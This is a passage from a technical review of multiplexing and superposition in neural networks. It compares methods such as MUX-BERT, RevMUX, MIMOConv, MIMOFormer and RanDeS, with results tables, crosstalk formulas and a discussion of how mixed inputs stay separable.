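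The table shows those results. GLUE is a set of nine language tests, and the average leaves out two of them. One of the two, CoLA, tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. A score of 0 on CoLA means the answers are no better than chance.

| Inputs | DataMUX, MNLI | MUX-BERT, MNLI | MUX-BERT, GLUE average | MUX-BERT, CoLA | MUX-BERT, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tested | 84.2 | 85.4 | 58.8 | 1.0× |
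| 2 | 63.3 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 55.6 | 2.0× |
| 5 | 60.7 | 77.2 | 80.3 | 12.3 | 4.9× |
| 10 | 59.1 | 73.6 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 9.8× |

Pretraining raised MNLI accuracy by more than 14 points at every number of inputs. It also made the loss from mixing clearer, since MUX-BERT scores more than 10 points lower with ten inputs than with one. In the abstract, Murahari, Deshpande and colleagues describe a loss of 1% to 4% for speedups of two and five times. With five inputs, MUX-BERT's GLUE average falls by 5 points and its MNLI accuracy by 7. The ELECTRA version loses only about 2 points on average with five inputs, but its score with one input was lower than MUX-BERT's.

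Most of the improvement over DataMUX seems to come from pretraining rather than from the new demultiplexer. A model pretrained with DataMUX's own method of mixing and separating inputs had a GLUE average of 83.2 with two inputs, 78.6 with five and 76.6 with ten. It did slightly better than MUX-BERT with two inputs and slightly worse with five or ten.

The CoLA results deserve more attention than the paper gives them. It leaves this test out of the average on the grounds that the test is small and its scores vary a lot between runs, but with ten inputs every run scored zero. Crosstalk might be especially harmful to judging grammar, which depends on exact words and their order. But mixing doesn't always destroy this ability. The version in which texts exchange information before mixing still scored 33 with ten inputs, and a larger MUX-BERT scored 47 with five.

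The larger model, with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, did better than the smaller one with two and five inputs. With ten inputs, however, it gave the same answer to every question on several tests. Changing how much copying it did during pretraining didn't help. A wider network should have more room for ten inputs, so this looks like a failure of training rather than a limit on what the activations can hold.

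Murahari, Deshpande and colleagues also compared the layers of MUX-BERT with those of ordinary BERT. Activations became much larger in MUX-BERT's last layer, perhaps in preparation for producing N separate answers. In the higher layers, attention (which lets each position draw information from others) focused on fewer positions than in BERT. They suggest this is because all the inputs have to share one attention pattern. Both explanations are guesses based on averages.

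Another way to make a model faster is to make it smaller. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and MUX-BERT with two inputs both run twice as fast as BERT, and MUX-BERT beats DistilBERT on one of three tests. TinyBERT, another compressed model with the same speedup, beats MUX-BERT on all three. When both run between four and five times as fast as BERT, the compressed AutoTinyBERT scores 91.4% on film reviews and MUX-BERT scores 86.9%. These compressed models needed extra data that MUX-BERT did not. The two approaches also work together, and removing some of MUX-BERT's weights doubled its speed again with little further drop in performance.

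### Multiplexing a frozen model

Retraining a whole model on mixtures takes a lot of compute and requires a separate copy of the model for each value of N. In *RevMUX*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead freeze the original model's weights and train only small networks around it.

RevMUX first runs each input separately through some of the model's early layers, usually the first 6 of BERT's 12. A trained projection then shrinks each vector from d numbers to d/N, so two inputs to BERT get 384 numbers each. Call the shrunken vectors i₁ and i₂. Two small trained networks, F and G, make each one depend on the other:

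o₁ = i₁ + F(i₂)

o₂ = i₂ + G(o₁)

RevMUX then joins o₁ and o₂ end to end into one vector of d numbers and passes it through the remaining layers. It splits the output in half and reverses the two steps, first subtracting G(o₁) from the second half to get i₂, then subtracting F(i₂) from the first half to get i₁. Another projection expands each result to full size for the classifier.

RevMUX therefore divides the vector between the inputs, whereas DataMUX sums them over all of it. The separation isn't perfect, because F and G add information about one input to the other's half, and the frozen layers then combine the halves freely. Those layers also change the vector, so the subtraction no longer exactly undoes the earlier addition. Training has to compensate for this, so part of its objective rewards recovered vectors that resemble the ones the model produces when it processes each input alone.

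With two inputs, the frozen BERT averaged 81.2% on four classification tasks, compared with 83.2% for one input. Training BERT's weights too raised the average to 81.8%. When Xu and colleagues replaced the small reversible networks with ordinary ones, the average was 80.9%, so reversibility contributed only about 0.4 points.

RevMUX mixed as many as 16 inputs, each with 48 numbers, and still averaged 75.7%, while DataMUX's fixed blocks had failed beyond 10 inputs. RevMUX's projections are trained, and they act on vectors that six layers have already processed, which probably explains much of the difference. But those six layers also limit the speedup, because if half of the network has to run separately for every input, mixing can save at most half of the work in the layers, however large N becomes. Xu and colleagues report that BERT needs 1.54 times less computation with two inputs. Skipping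 the separate layers raises this to about 2.07 times but lowers accuracy.

Xu and colleagues tested three sizes of T5, a family of models that produce text from text, on the same four tasks, and the larger models lost more. Computation here is the number of arithmetic operations, in trillions, needed to process a test set, averaged over the tasks.

| T5 model | Accuracy, one input | Accuracy, two mixed | Computation, one input | Computation, two mixed |
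|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 82.2 | 79.4 | 11.9 | 8.2 |
| Base | 89.3 | 82.5 | 49.7 | 34.5 |
| Large | 91.9 | 82.6 | 170.6 | 119.6 |

With two mixed inputs, the large model was hardly more accurate than the small model with one, and it needed ten times as much computation, so a smaller T5 is the better choice. The large model lost the most accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where it fell from 87% to 65%. We would expect this pattern if a low baseline had made DataMUX's losses look small, though adding multiplexing to a large frozen model may also be harder than training a model with it.

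With Llama-3 8B, a much larger model, average accuracy instead rose from 78.2% with one input to 86.4% with two mixed inputs. This comparison favours RevMUX, which had trained on labelled examples of each task, while the single-input model had only a written instruction. The instruction was also a poor fit for some tasks. For example, it was worded for entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) even when the task was to recognise paraphrases. Ordinary small networks without the reversible design reached 85.9%, so nearly all of the gain came from training on the tasks. A fair test would have trained similar networks for one input at a time.

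### Generated text and practical use

In this experiment, Llama answered with a single token, such as "yes" or "no". Generating longer answers from mixed inputs would be harder. A language model writes one token at a time and adds each to its input, so an error in one channel affects every later token in that channel. If each word had a 1% chance of being wrong because of crosstalk, a 100-word answer would be free of such errors only about 37% of the time. The N answers would also end at different points, leaving some channels empty while others continued.

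Recent work on generative models uses related ideas to combine parts of one text instead of separate inputs. *SuperThoughts* (2026) compresses pairs of tokens from a model's written reasoning into single vectors. At each step, the main model predicts one token of the next pair and a small extra module predicts the other. *MUX* (ICLR 2026) trains a model to produce vectors that are weighted sums of several reasoning steps. The weights depend on position, and with suitable weights the original steps can be recovered exactly. In both cases, the combined parts belong to one chain of reasoning, so they are supposed to influence one another.

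*Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) applies superposition to language model training. The model first trains on groups of tokens combined into single vectors, predicting the next group without regard to order, and then trains on ordinary text. Models trained this way did better than the baseline, but they never had to return a separate answer for each of several inputs. According to the paper, combining input tokens like this has little direct precedent in language model pretraining.

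Nobody has publicly reported a deployed system that answers different users' requests by summing them. Murahari, Deshpande and colleagues wrote in 2023 that earlier multiplexing methods were not good enough for deployment, and Xu and colleagues say large-scale and real-time use still need testing. Work on running language models for many users also uses the word "multiplexing", but sometimes with a different meaning. In *Towards High-Goodput LLM Serving with Prefill-decode Multiplexing* (2025), for example, it means sharing hardware between reading a prompt and writing the answer, while the users' inputs stay in separate vectors.

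## What keeps the inputs apart inside nonlinear layers?

Random codes make signals separable in a sum, but they do not guarantee that the signals stay separable after a network applies a nonlinear function to that sum. To return separate answers, the network must stay close to linear or give each input its own part of the activation vector, and even then some mixing usually remains. Researchers have proposed designs of both kinds, but it is unclear which resembles what the multiplexed language models in the last section learned.

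### How ReLU mixes two signals

Multiplying a sum of vectors by a weight matrix gives the same result as multiplying each vector separately and adding the products. ReLU lacks this property, which is why, in the first section, it gave 1 for the sum of 3 and −2 but 3 when applied to each number separately and the results were added. ReLU makes no such error when two inputs contribute numbers with the same sign to a neuron. When the signs differ, the result for the sum is too low by the smaller of the two absolute values, which is 2 in this example. With random codes, the signs differ at about half of the neurons.

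ReLU can mix inputs even when their codes are at exact right angles. In the first section's 45-degree example, the directions were (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Storing 2 along the first and 3 along the second gives (−0.71, 3.54), which ReLU turns into (0, 3.54). Both readouts then return 2.5. No later layer can recover the original 2 and 3, because storing 2.5 along each direction would have produced the same vector.

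Menet and colleagues state what a multiplexed network needs instead. Let f be the network, a₁ and a₂ the codes, and u₁ the unbinding step for the first channel. They want

u₁(f(a₁ ⊙ x₁ + a₂ ⊙ x₂)) ≈ u₁(f(a₁ ⊙ x₁)) + u₁(f(a₂ ⊙ x₂)) ≈ f(x₁) + noise

The first approximation is that the network's response to the sum is the sum of its responses to the parts, which is exact if f is linear. The second is that unbinding turns the network's response to a coded input into its response to the plain input. Linearity doesn't guarantee this. If a code flips the signs of some entries before a matrix combines them, flipping signs again afterwards doesn't generally recover the result for the plain input. A learned unbinding step can compensate.

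### One attention pattern for every input

Transformers also mix channels through attention. At each position, the network computes a query, a key and a value. The inner product of one position's query with another position's key is a score. For each query, the network takes the exponential of the scores and scales the results to add up to 1. These weights determine how much of each value moves to the query's position.

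If the queries and keys are sums over N inputs, each attention score is a single number that adds up N² products, N of which pair a query and a key from the same input. The codes can make the other products small, but the N same-input scores still add together. Menet and colleagues point out that this in effect multiplies the attention weights of all the inputs, because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials.

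Suppose input A has a score of 3 for the first of two positions and 0 for the second. Alone, A would take about 95% of its information from the first position. Input B has the opposite scores, so alone it would take about 95% from the second. When the two are mixed, both positions score 3, so each gets a weight of 50% for both inputs. Longer codes would not help, because this example has no crosstalk between codes.

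### Separate subspaces in DataMUX

Murahari and colleagues devised a way for attention to keep mixed inputs apart. Every weight matrix maps a set of perpendicular input directions one-to-one onto a set of perpendicular output directions, stretching or shrinking each by some factor. These directions are its singular vectors, and the factors are its singular values. Suppose the input singular vectors are divided into N groups, one for each input, and each input's vectors lie entirely in the space spanned by its group. The matrix then maps each input to its own output space, and can transform it without mixing it with the others.

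Applying this to the matrix that produces values keeps the inputs' contents separate. If the query and key matrices have matching groups, the products between different inputs also disappear. The N same-input scores still add up to one shared attention pattern, but this doesn't stop a later layer from separating the values. Murahari and colleagues suggest that the averaging could even help as regularisation, a constraint that discourages a network from fitting accidents of its training data.

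The construction can also avoid the shared pattern, because each attention layer has several heads that compute their own scores. If a head's query or key matrix has singular values of zero for every input but one, its scores depend only on that input. If a later step then keeps only that input's values from the head, A and B in the example can each have their own 95% pattern.

The assumptions are demanding. Forty separate subspaces in 768 dimensions can average only about 19 dimensions each, and the codes in the experiments don't create such subspaces. Both the orthogonal matrices and the elementwise codes map the whole space onto itself, so the inputs would stay in small subspaces only if the word vectors already occupied few dimensions. Training could produce such vectors, but the paper doesn't show that it did. The construction also covers only attention, not the feed-forward layers,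 where a nonlinearity acts on each neuron.

To see how much the heads matter, Murahari and colleagues trained a version with 2 heads per layer instead of 12. It still recovered nearly every token from mixtures of up to 20 inputs, and did about as well as the 12-head model on classification. With 12 layers, it had only 24 heads in total, or roughly one for each of 20 inputs. Murahari and colleagues accept that their construction doesn't fully explain what the models learn, and present it as proof that multiplexing is possible under certain assumptions.

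The two-head model may have worked with averaged attention because its tasks needed little more. Menet and colleagues make this argument about DataMUX in general, citing Hassid and colleagues (2022) as evidence that DataMUX's language tasks don't require attention layers.

### Nearly linear layers for images

Menet and colleagues instead tried to make the whole network preserve inner products, so that coded inputs, which start out nearly at right angles, would stay that way. But Menet and colleagues also prove that any function that preserves all inner products is linear, and a stack of linear layers can do no more than a single one. The network therefore has to give up some of this preservation to compute nonlinear functions.

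The image network MIMOConv first runs each image separately through one layer, which turns the three colour values at each pixel into 64 features. It then binds the features at each pixel with the image's code, adds the images together and runs the remaining layers once. Finally, a separate learned matrix extracts each image's features, and a shared classifier labels them. The first layer allows longer codes, which are needed because even codes of 16 numbers often overlap badly.

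Three parts of the design keep the shared layers close to linear. Skip connections add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal passes through unchanged. A regulariser penalises weights that change inner products. For an ordinary layer with a weight matrix W, the equivalent penalty would be

(γ/2) × ‖W Wᵀ − I‖²

where Wᵀ is the transpose of W, I is the identity matrix, ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and γ sets the strength. The penalty is zero when the rows of W all have length one and are at right angles to each other. The version for convolutional layers also compares each filter with shifted copies of the filters.

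The third part is a parametric ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a learned factor b instead of replacing them with zero. It is an ordinary ReLU at b = 0 and linear at b = 1. In between, its mixing error is 1 − b times that of an ordinary ReLU. Training starts at b = 0.5, where the function turns 3 and −2 into 3 and −1, which add up to 2. Applied to the sum of 3 and −2, it gives 1, so the error is 1, compared with 2 for an ordinary ReLU.

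Menet and colleagues tested MIMOConv on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They based it on WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer convolutional network.

| Network | Images per pass | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 | 96.8% | 81.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10 with the regulariser | 1 | 97.3% | 82.4% |
| MIMOConv | 1 | 97.5% | 83.2% |
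| MIMOConv | 2 | 96.9% | 82.3% |
| MIMOConv | 4 | 95.6% | 78.4% |

The paper reports a slight gain in accuracy with two images, but only relative to the plain WideResNet. Compared with MIMOConv on one image, mixing two lowers accuracy by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100, and mixing four lowers it by 1.9 and 4.8 points. These are still small losses for a network that does about a quarter of the computation per image. In *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025), which also binds and adds inputs before processing them, the same type of network scored 97.0% with two image tasks and 93.1% with eight.

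On handwritten digits, a much smaller MIMOConv classified 80.4% of images correctly when 16 were mixed together, compared with 52.9% for DataMUX. Menet and colleagues credit the improvement to both the regulariser and the binding method, which keeps neighbouring pixels together, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of near-linearity.

Tests of individual parts give some support to the theory. The regulariser improved accuracy with one image and improved it more with two, though too much of it made the network worse. Starting the network as close as possible to linear also reduced accuracy. Ordinary ReLU did better than the parametric version with two images and a short training run, but the reverse was true with five images and longer training.

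More surprisingly, the learned values of b made the activation functions strongly nonlinear when the mixture contained few images, and closer to linear only when it contained more. Menet and colleagues say it is unclear whether accuracy falls because the images interfere or because the network loses useful nonlinearity as training reduces interference.

### Attention on a grid of channels

Their transformer, MIMOFormer, avoids the shared attention pattern by changing how attention works. It builds on the Performer, which replaces the exponential of a score with the inner product of two longer vectors, φ(key) and φ(query). Leaving out the scaling of the weights, the output for one query is

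output = (value₁ φ(key₁)ᵀ + value₂ φ(key₂)ᵀ + …) × φ(query)

The network can compute the table in brackets once and reuse it for every query. In MIMOFormer, this table can hold the value–key products of several inputs. Each value stays tied to its own input's key as long as the network forms these products before adding them. The network can then add the queries too, because a coded key matches mainly the query with the same code. In the earlier example, A's values would keep roughly the 95-to-5 proportions and B's would keep the reverse.

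This shares the work of applying the queries, but the network still has to form the products for each input. A second arrangement first adds up the keys and values across inputs, so the table takes little compute to build, and then applies each input's query separately. The output also contains other inputs' values with the wrong weights, but those values carry different codes, so unbinding turns them into noise.

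MIMOFormer combines both arrangements by placing the inputs on a grid. It sums queries along one side and keys and values along the other. With an N-by-N grid, attention takes 1/N as much computation per input, or half as much for four inputs. The network separates the inputs after every layer and binds them again for the next, so each sum passes through only one layer.

Menet and colleagues prove several bounds on how often crosstalk changes a score by more than a fraction α. Let n be the number of inputs on the grid, D the length of the queries and keys, and c the cosine between the intended query and key. For vectors of similar length, one bound on the probability is typically about

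2(n − 1) × exp(−Dα²c²/(2(n − 1)²))

This bound shrinks exponentially as D grows, so the separation becomes exact in the limit. But it guarantees very little at the sizes they tested. With four inputs, D = 64, c = 1 and α = 0.5, it exceeds 1. Another of their bounds, roughly (n − 1)/(Dα²c²), gives 19% for four inputs and 94% for sixteen. Menet and colleagues argue that large language models should do better because their vectors have thousands of entries. But each attention head computes its scores from only a share of those entries. In Menet and colleagues' own models with 512-entry vectors, each head used 64.

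They then tested MIMOFormer on five tasks from Long Range Arena, a benchmark of long sequences that includes nested arithmetic, film reviews read byte by byte, and images read pixel by pixel. The abstract gives losses of 1.07 and 3.43 points with two and four inputs, but according to the results table, both sides of the grid have length N, so N = 2 means four inputs and N = 4 means sixteen. The operation counts fit this reading, because those for attention itself fall by half and by three quarters.

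The table below gives average accuracy for models with several layers (deep) and with one layer but more heads (wide). The operation counts, in billions per input, are for the deep model on film reviews.

| Network | Deep models | Wide models | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performer, one input | 60.0% | 60.9% | 90.5 |
| 2-by-2 grid, attention only | 58.6% | 59.9% | 84.1 |
| 2-by-2 grid, attention and feed-forward layers | 56.0% | 57.1% | 55.0 |
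| 4-by-4 grid, attention only | 54.8% | 57.5% | 80.8 |
| 4-by-4 grid, attention and feed-forward layers | 45.0% | 47.8% | 37.2 |

The losses in the abstract are for wide models that mix inputs only during attention. The 4-by-4 versions of these models needed a warm-up with fewer inputs to train well. On film reviews, mixing only during attention cuts operations by 7% with the smaller grid and 11% with the larger one, because most of the computation happens outside attention. Mixing in the feed-forward layers cuts far more operations but also lowers accuracy much more. On the larger grid, the deep model scored 50.3% on deciding whether a path connects two circles, which is no better than guessing.

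### Tasks that need exact attention

Two synthetic tasks show more directly what happens when inputs share an attention pattern. In associative recall, a network receives a sequence of symbol pairs, such as a2 c4 b3, and must answer 2 when prompted with a. In the induction head task, it must find an earlier occurrence of a special marker and repeat the symbol that followed it. Both tasks require the network to attend to one position, which differs from input to input.

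With two inputs (N = 2), MIMOFormer scored 96.5% on associative recall and 99.4% on the induction task. DataMUX scored 20.0% and 6.1%, although it had reached 99% on recall with a single input. Guessing among the 20 symbols would give 5%. Menet and colleagues attribute the difference to the shared attention pattern, and the size of DataMUX's drop makes this plausible.

But the networks were tiny, and training was sometimes erratic. The Performer, which processes one input at a time, averaged only 32% on the induction task and varied widely between runs. A larger DataMUX model might also learn to give each input its own attention heads, as Murahari and colleagues' construction allows. The results show that ordinary multiplexed attention can fail badly at precise lookup, but they don't show that it always will.

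### Superposing or partitioning

A network could avoid nonlinear mixing by giving each input its own neurons. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it can't mix inputs that never share a neuron. The network would then be running several smaller networks side by side. Murahari and colleagues' construction instead gives each input its own directions. This keeps the inputs apart in linear steps, but ReLU can still mix them, as the 45-degree example shows.

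*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) reserves the term "computing in superposition" for networks that use more features than they have neurons. A network doesn't meet this standard just by spreading every input over all its neurons, because twenty inputs that each need 30 dimensions, for example, would fit into a 768-dimensional vector without overlap.

Some networks clearly do divide their neurons among the inputs. In *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) trained image networks that receive two or three images at once and have a separate classifier for each. To see which neurons responded to which image, they held one image fixed, varied the others and measured how much each neuron's value changed before the nonlinearity. With two images, every neuron responded to one and hardly at all to the other, and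 the same pattern held for almost every neuron with three.

Sun, Ramé and colleagues (2022), in *Towards efficient feature sharing in MIMO architectures*, explain why the classifiers share few features. If two classifiers read the same feature, and it indicates that a flower is present, neither can tell which image contains the flower, so it is safer for each to have its own features. The researchers measured sharing by comparing the weights that the two classifiers gave to each feature. The overlap was 4.9% in a small network and 8.2% in a wider one.

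Their networks combined images by cutting patches from each, so each position in the final layer mainly described one image. To remove the ambiguity, they hid the other image's positions before classifying each image, and feature sharing rose to about 99%. Accuracy became unstable at first, probably because one feature could mean horizontal edges in one image and vertical edges in the other. Starting both input layers with the same weights solved this. The images then shared features but still used different positions.

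Networks don't always learn a good partition by themselves. In *Ex uno plures* (2021), accuracy fell significantly when a standard image network had to handle three images at once, while explicitly assigning neurons to subnetworks let it handle many more. The paper suggests that the more inputs a network has, the harder it is for the network to learn that they are unrelated.

It is harder to tell how DataMUX keeps its inputs apart. Its fixed blocks failed, but that rules out only one crude partition, since Xu and colleagues got learned blocks to work with more inputs. Its MNLI results provide little evidence of overlap, because much narrower networks do almost as well on that task.

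The results for named entity recognition suggest more strongly that inputs share some neurons. In Murahari and colleagues' plots, the multiplexed model still scores about 70 with 40 inputs, while the narrowest ordinary transformer scores below 50. A strict partition would leave each input with only 19 neurons per layer, fewer than the narrow transformer's 24. However, the multiplexed model also had a copying warm-up and a separate demultiplexer, which could have raised its score.

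MIMOConv's learned activation functions are strongly nonlinear with few images and closer to linear with more. This could be another clue, but it would fit two explanations. The network may partition its inputs when there are few, since strong nonlinearity does no harm in a partitioned network, and overlap them more as their number grows. Or it may overlap its inputs even when there are few, and tolerate more interference in that case.

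Havasi and colleagues' test could help settle this for DataMUX and MIMOConv, but neither paper reports it. A neuron that responds to several inputs would rule out a partition by neurons, but not one by directions. To test for a partition by directions, researchers could vary one input at a time, find the directions in which the activation vector moves, and measure how much these directions overlap between channels. They could also remove the directions used by one channel and check whether the other channels' answers change.

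## Where does the shared capacity come from, and what does sharing cost?

Trained networks usually have more weights than one task needs, and additional inputs or models can use the spare capacity. Sharing leaves less room in the activations for each input when several pass through a network together, and less room in the weights for each model when several are stored together.

### Spare weights and spare dimensions

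The main evidence for spare capacity comes from pruning, or deleting some of a trained network's connections. Havasi and colleagues, whose image networks divided their neurons among the inputs, cite earlier findings that pruning can remove 70% to 80% of the connections without reducing accuracy. They infer that a network has room for three or four independent subnetworks.

This argument is about weights, which far outnumber neurons. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs produces a 768-dimensional activation vector but has 589,824 weights. If four images each get a quarter of the neurons, each has 192 neurons and 192 × 192 = 36,864 weights, a sixteenth of the total. The other three quarters of the weights connect neurons that belong to different images, so they are useless. Sun and colleagues blame this quadratic loss for such networks' poor performance with many inputs.

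If three subnetworks each have their own neurons, each gets a ninth of the weights, or 11%, well below the 20% to 30% that remain after pruning. Pruning can also keep the most useful connections wherever they are, while a separate subnetwork can use only the connections inside its block. So the pruning argument probably overestimates how many separate subnetworks will fit.

If the inputs instead share neurons but have different codes, every input can use all the weights, and the number of dimensions becomes the limit.

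Room in the weights matters more when a large network stores many small ones. According to Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition*, the number that fit depends on the small networks' total parameter count rather than their neuron count. The errors in that paper's construction grew too much from layer to layer, so *Circuits in Superposition 2* presents a corrected version.

### One network as an ensemble

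In the networks of Havasi and colleagues, the first layer receives a stack of M images. This is equivalent to transforming each image with its own learned weights and adding the results, so those weights act as codes. During training, the researchers choose the M images independently, and each of the M classifiers must label its own image. The extra input and output weights add only 0.03% to a network of 36.5 million weights.

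At test time, Havasi and colleagues give the network M copies of one image and average the M predictions. Ensembling, which means averaging the predictions of several models, normally requires running several separately trained networks. It works best when the models make different mistakes.

To test whether the subnetworks had learned different solutions, the researchers trained a small network with three of them and gradually blended the input and output weights of one subnetwork with those of another. Each subnetwork had its own region of high accuracy, and the blends between these regions were less accurate. In a network with a single input image and three classifiers, all three classifiers reached the same solution and made nearly identical predictions. In a larger multi-input network, the subnetworks' predictions differed from each other as much as those of separately trained networks.

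The table gives results for the larger network.

| | One ordinary network | One network, three copies of the image | Four separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 96.0% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy | 79.8% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| Time per image | 0.63 ms | 0.64 ms | 2.54 ms |

On CIFAR-100, the average gap between the network's confidence and its actual accuracy also fell, from 8.6 to 2.2 percentage points.

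Each subnetwork becomes slightly less accurate as more subnetworks share the network. The ensemble does best with two to four subnetworks, where averaging their predictions more than makes up for this loss. In multiplexing, averaging can't make up for the loss because each image needs its own answer.

Other tests support the idea that the subnetworks use up spare capacity. A stronger penalty on large weights, which limits what a network can learn, did more harm to networks with more subnetworks. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the standard ResNet-50 didn't have enough capacity for two independent subnetworks. Havasi and colleagues solved this by giving both subnetworks the same image in 60% of training examples, which let them share features. Accuracy was then 77.5%, against 76.1% for the ordinary network.

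Small networks may have too little capacity even for easy tasks. Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles for Industrial Image Classification*, tested a network with only 80,865 weights on pictures of five industrial parts. An ordinary network classified 97.7% of the pictures correctly, compared with 96.6% for a multi-input version with three subnetworks and 98.5% for eight separate networks. The multi-input network was still about as good as the separate networks at giving high uncertainty to pictures it was likely to get wrong, including pictures of unfamiliar parts.

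### Switching between speed and accuracy

A multiplexed network can also be used as an ensemble when there are fewer inputs than channels. Menet and colleagues trained a four-channel version of their image network that can run in three modes. The fast mode puts a different image in each channel, the middle mode puts each of two images in two channels, and the slow mode puts the same image in all four. When an image has several channels, the network averages their outputs.

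The table compares this switchable network with networks trained for a fixed number of images.

| Images per pass | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, switchable | CIFAR-100, fixed | CIFAR-100, switchable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 97.1% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 96.4% | 82.3% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 95.6% | 95.4% | 78.4% | 78.2% |

A server could use this network to process images four at a time when it is busy and one at a time otherwise, without loading different weights. However, the network is up to 1.8 points less accurate than the fixed networks. The gap is widest in the middle mode on both datasets, perhaps because Menet and colleagues never trained the network in that mode. They used the fast mode for 80% of training batches and the slow mode for the other 20%.

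Only some networks seem to need training on copies of the same input to handle them well. The multiplexed language model MUX-BERT, which was trained only with different texts in its channels, performed worse when every channel held the same text. Havasi and colleagues' networks were also trained on independent inputs, except on ImageNet, yet they handled copies well. Their subnetworks barely respond to each other's images, so copies should make little difference.

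### Many models in one set of weights

Cheung and colleagues use codes to superpose weights instead of inputs. Suppose a layer needs a different weight matrix for each of K tasks, W₁ to W_K. Each task gets a random code, C₁ to C_K, which is a matrix with an inverse. The layer stores only the sum

W = W₁C₁⁻¹ + W₂C₂⁻¹ + … + W_K C_K⁻¹

To retrieve the first model, the user multiplies the sum by its code:

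WC₁ = W₁ + (W₂C₂⁻¹C₁ + … + W_K C_K⁻¹C₁)

The part in brackets is crosstalk. In practice, the network applies the code to the layer's input x and calculates W(C₁x), which gives the same result. The simplest codes are sign codes like those in multiplexing, but here the network processes only one input at a time, so all the crosstalk comes from the other models' weights.

A neuron's output depends on its weights only through their inner product with the input. If all the weight vectors have the same length, the crosstalk in this inner product follows the same formula as for summed signals. Its standard deviation is about √((K − 1)/d) times the product of the lengths of the weight and input vectors, where d is the number of inputs to the layer. With K = 50 models, the square root is 0.15 for a layer with 2,048 inputs and 0.62 for one with 128. On the same scale, the wanted output is the cosine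 between the neuron's own weights and the input. If that cosine is 0.3, the crosstalk is about half the size of the signal in the wider layer and twice its size in the narrower one.

Cheung and colleagues trained the shared weights on one task after another, rather than training separate models and adding them together. Training this way causes catastrophic forgetting in ordinary networks, where learning a new task ruins performance on old ones. In theory, training with one task's code changes that task's model almost as training it alone would, and the change looks like random noise under the other codes.

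Their main test used fifty versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels shuffled differently, and 1,000 training steps per version. After all fifty, the network with sign codes averaged 97.6% accuracy on the last ten tasks, compared with 61.8% for an ordinary network. Two earlier methods for preventing forgetting had scored 97.0% and 97.2%. This average leaves out the oldest tasks, which are most exposed to forgetting, but the researchers also tracked accuracy on the first task throughout. With 2,048 neurons in each hidden layer, it hardly changed during the next 49 tasks. It fell more in networks with fewer neurons.

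Adding more models made retrieval worse. In a test with slowly rotating pictures of clothes, the researchers changed the code either every 100 steps, which made ten models, or every step, which made a thousand. The thousand-model version was less accurate, though still better than a network with no codes. Possible reasons are more crosstalk and less training data for each model.

Random rotations are impractical here because the code for each new task takes as much storage as a new square layer. They worked slightly better than sign codes in networks with 256 neurons per layer, but the difference became negligible in larger ones.

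### Random codes for fine-tuned models

Many specialised models start from the same pretrained model, which fine-tuning changes slightly. *RanDeS* (Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) keeps one copy of the pretrained weights and superposes only each fine-tuned model's differences from them. The shared weights therefore stay free of crosstalk.

RanDeS codes each difference in two steps. It shuffles layers of the same type, so one model's changes to its third layer might be added to another's changes to its seventh. It also randomly flips the signs of whole columns in each weight matrix. To use one of the models, a program reverses both steps for that model, multiplies the result by a constant chosen on held-out test examples, and adds it to the pretrained weights. A random seed is enough to reproduce the codes, so each additional model needs almost no extra storage.

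RanDeS averaged 89.9% accuracy with eight fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model for classifying images. The separate models averaged 90.3%, and adding the differences without codes gave 69.8%. The next table shows results for a larger version of CLIP.

| Models in the sum | Separate models | Sum without codes | RanDeS | Storage, separate models | Storage, RanDeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 10.5 GB | 2.9 GB |
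| 14 | 93.5% | 79.1% | 93.0% | 18.2 GB | 2.9 GB |
| 20 | 94.2% | 73.8% | 93.5% | 25.8 GB | 2.9 GB |

These losses are small given the amount of crosstalk. With 20 models, the retrieved difference is mostly crosstalk, as it was for 20 summed signals, yet the retrieved model behaves almost the same as the original. This is probably because the wanted changes line up with the model's inputs, while the crosstalk points in random directions and mostly cancels out in each neuron's inner product.

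This works well only if the codes preserve lengths. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the random signs with numbers from a normal distribution, accuracy fell substantially.

RanDeS saves storage but doesn't make the models run faster. Rebuilding one of the larger CLIP models took about 0.66 seconds, and the rebuilt model then processed inputs like any other. Zhou and colleagues, like Cheung and colleagues, show that weights have plenty of room for extra models, but not how many inputs an activation vector can carry.

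Sometimes a sum of weight changes works without any codes. In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, seven versions of CLIP with different pretraining each have their own update for the same task. Applying the sum of all seven updates to every version gave an average accuracy of 90.1% on eight tasks, compared with 90.3% when each version used only its own update and 59.9% with no update. Leaving a version's own update out of the sum returned accuracy to 59.9%, so the other six updates had almost no effect on that version.

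The updates were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of about 0.001 in absolute value, whereas two updates trained for the same version and task from different random seeds had a cosine of 0.42. But near-orthogonality can't be the whole explanation, because a single update trained on all seven versions together reached 89.3%, so one update can work for several models. The method also wouldn't help with the problem RanDeS solves, because the fine-tuned models in RanDeS all share one set of pretrained weights, and those weights can't determine which update applies.

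### Shared representations and multitasking

Research on human multitasking suggests another limit on sharing. *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (Petri, Musslick and colleagues, 2017) defines a task as a mapping from one kind of input to one kind of response, such as naming the colour of a word's ink. Two tasks conflict if they use the same kind of input or response. For example, naming the ink colour conflicts with reading the word aloud, because both need speech.

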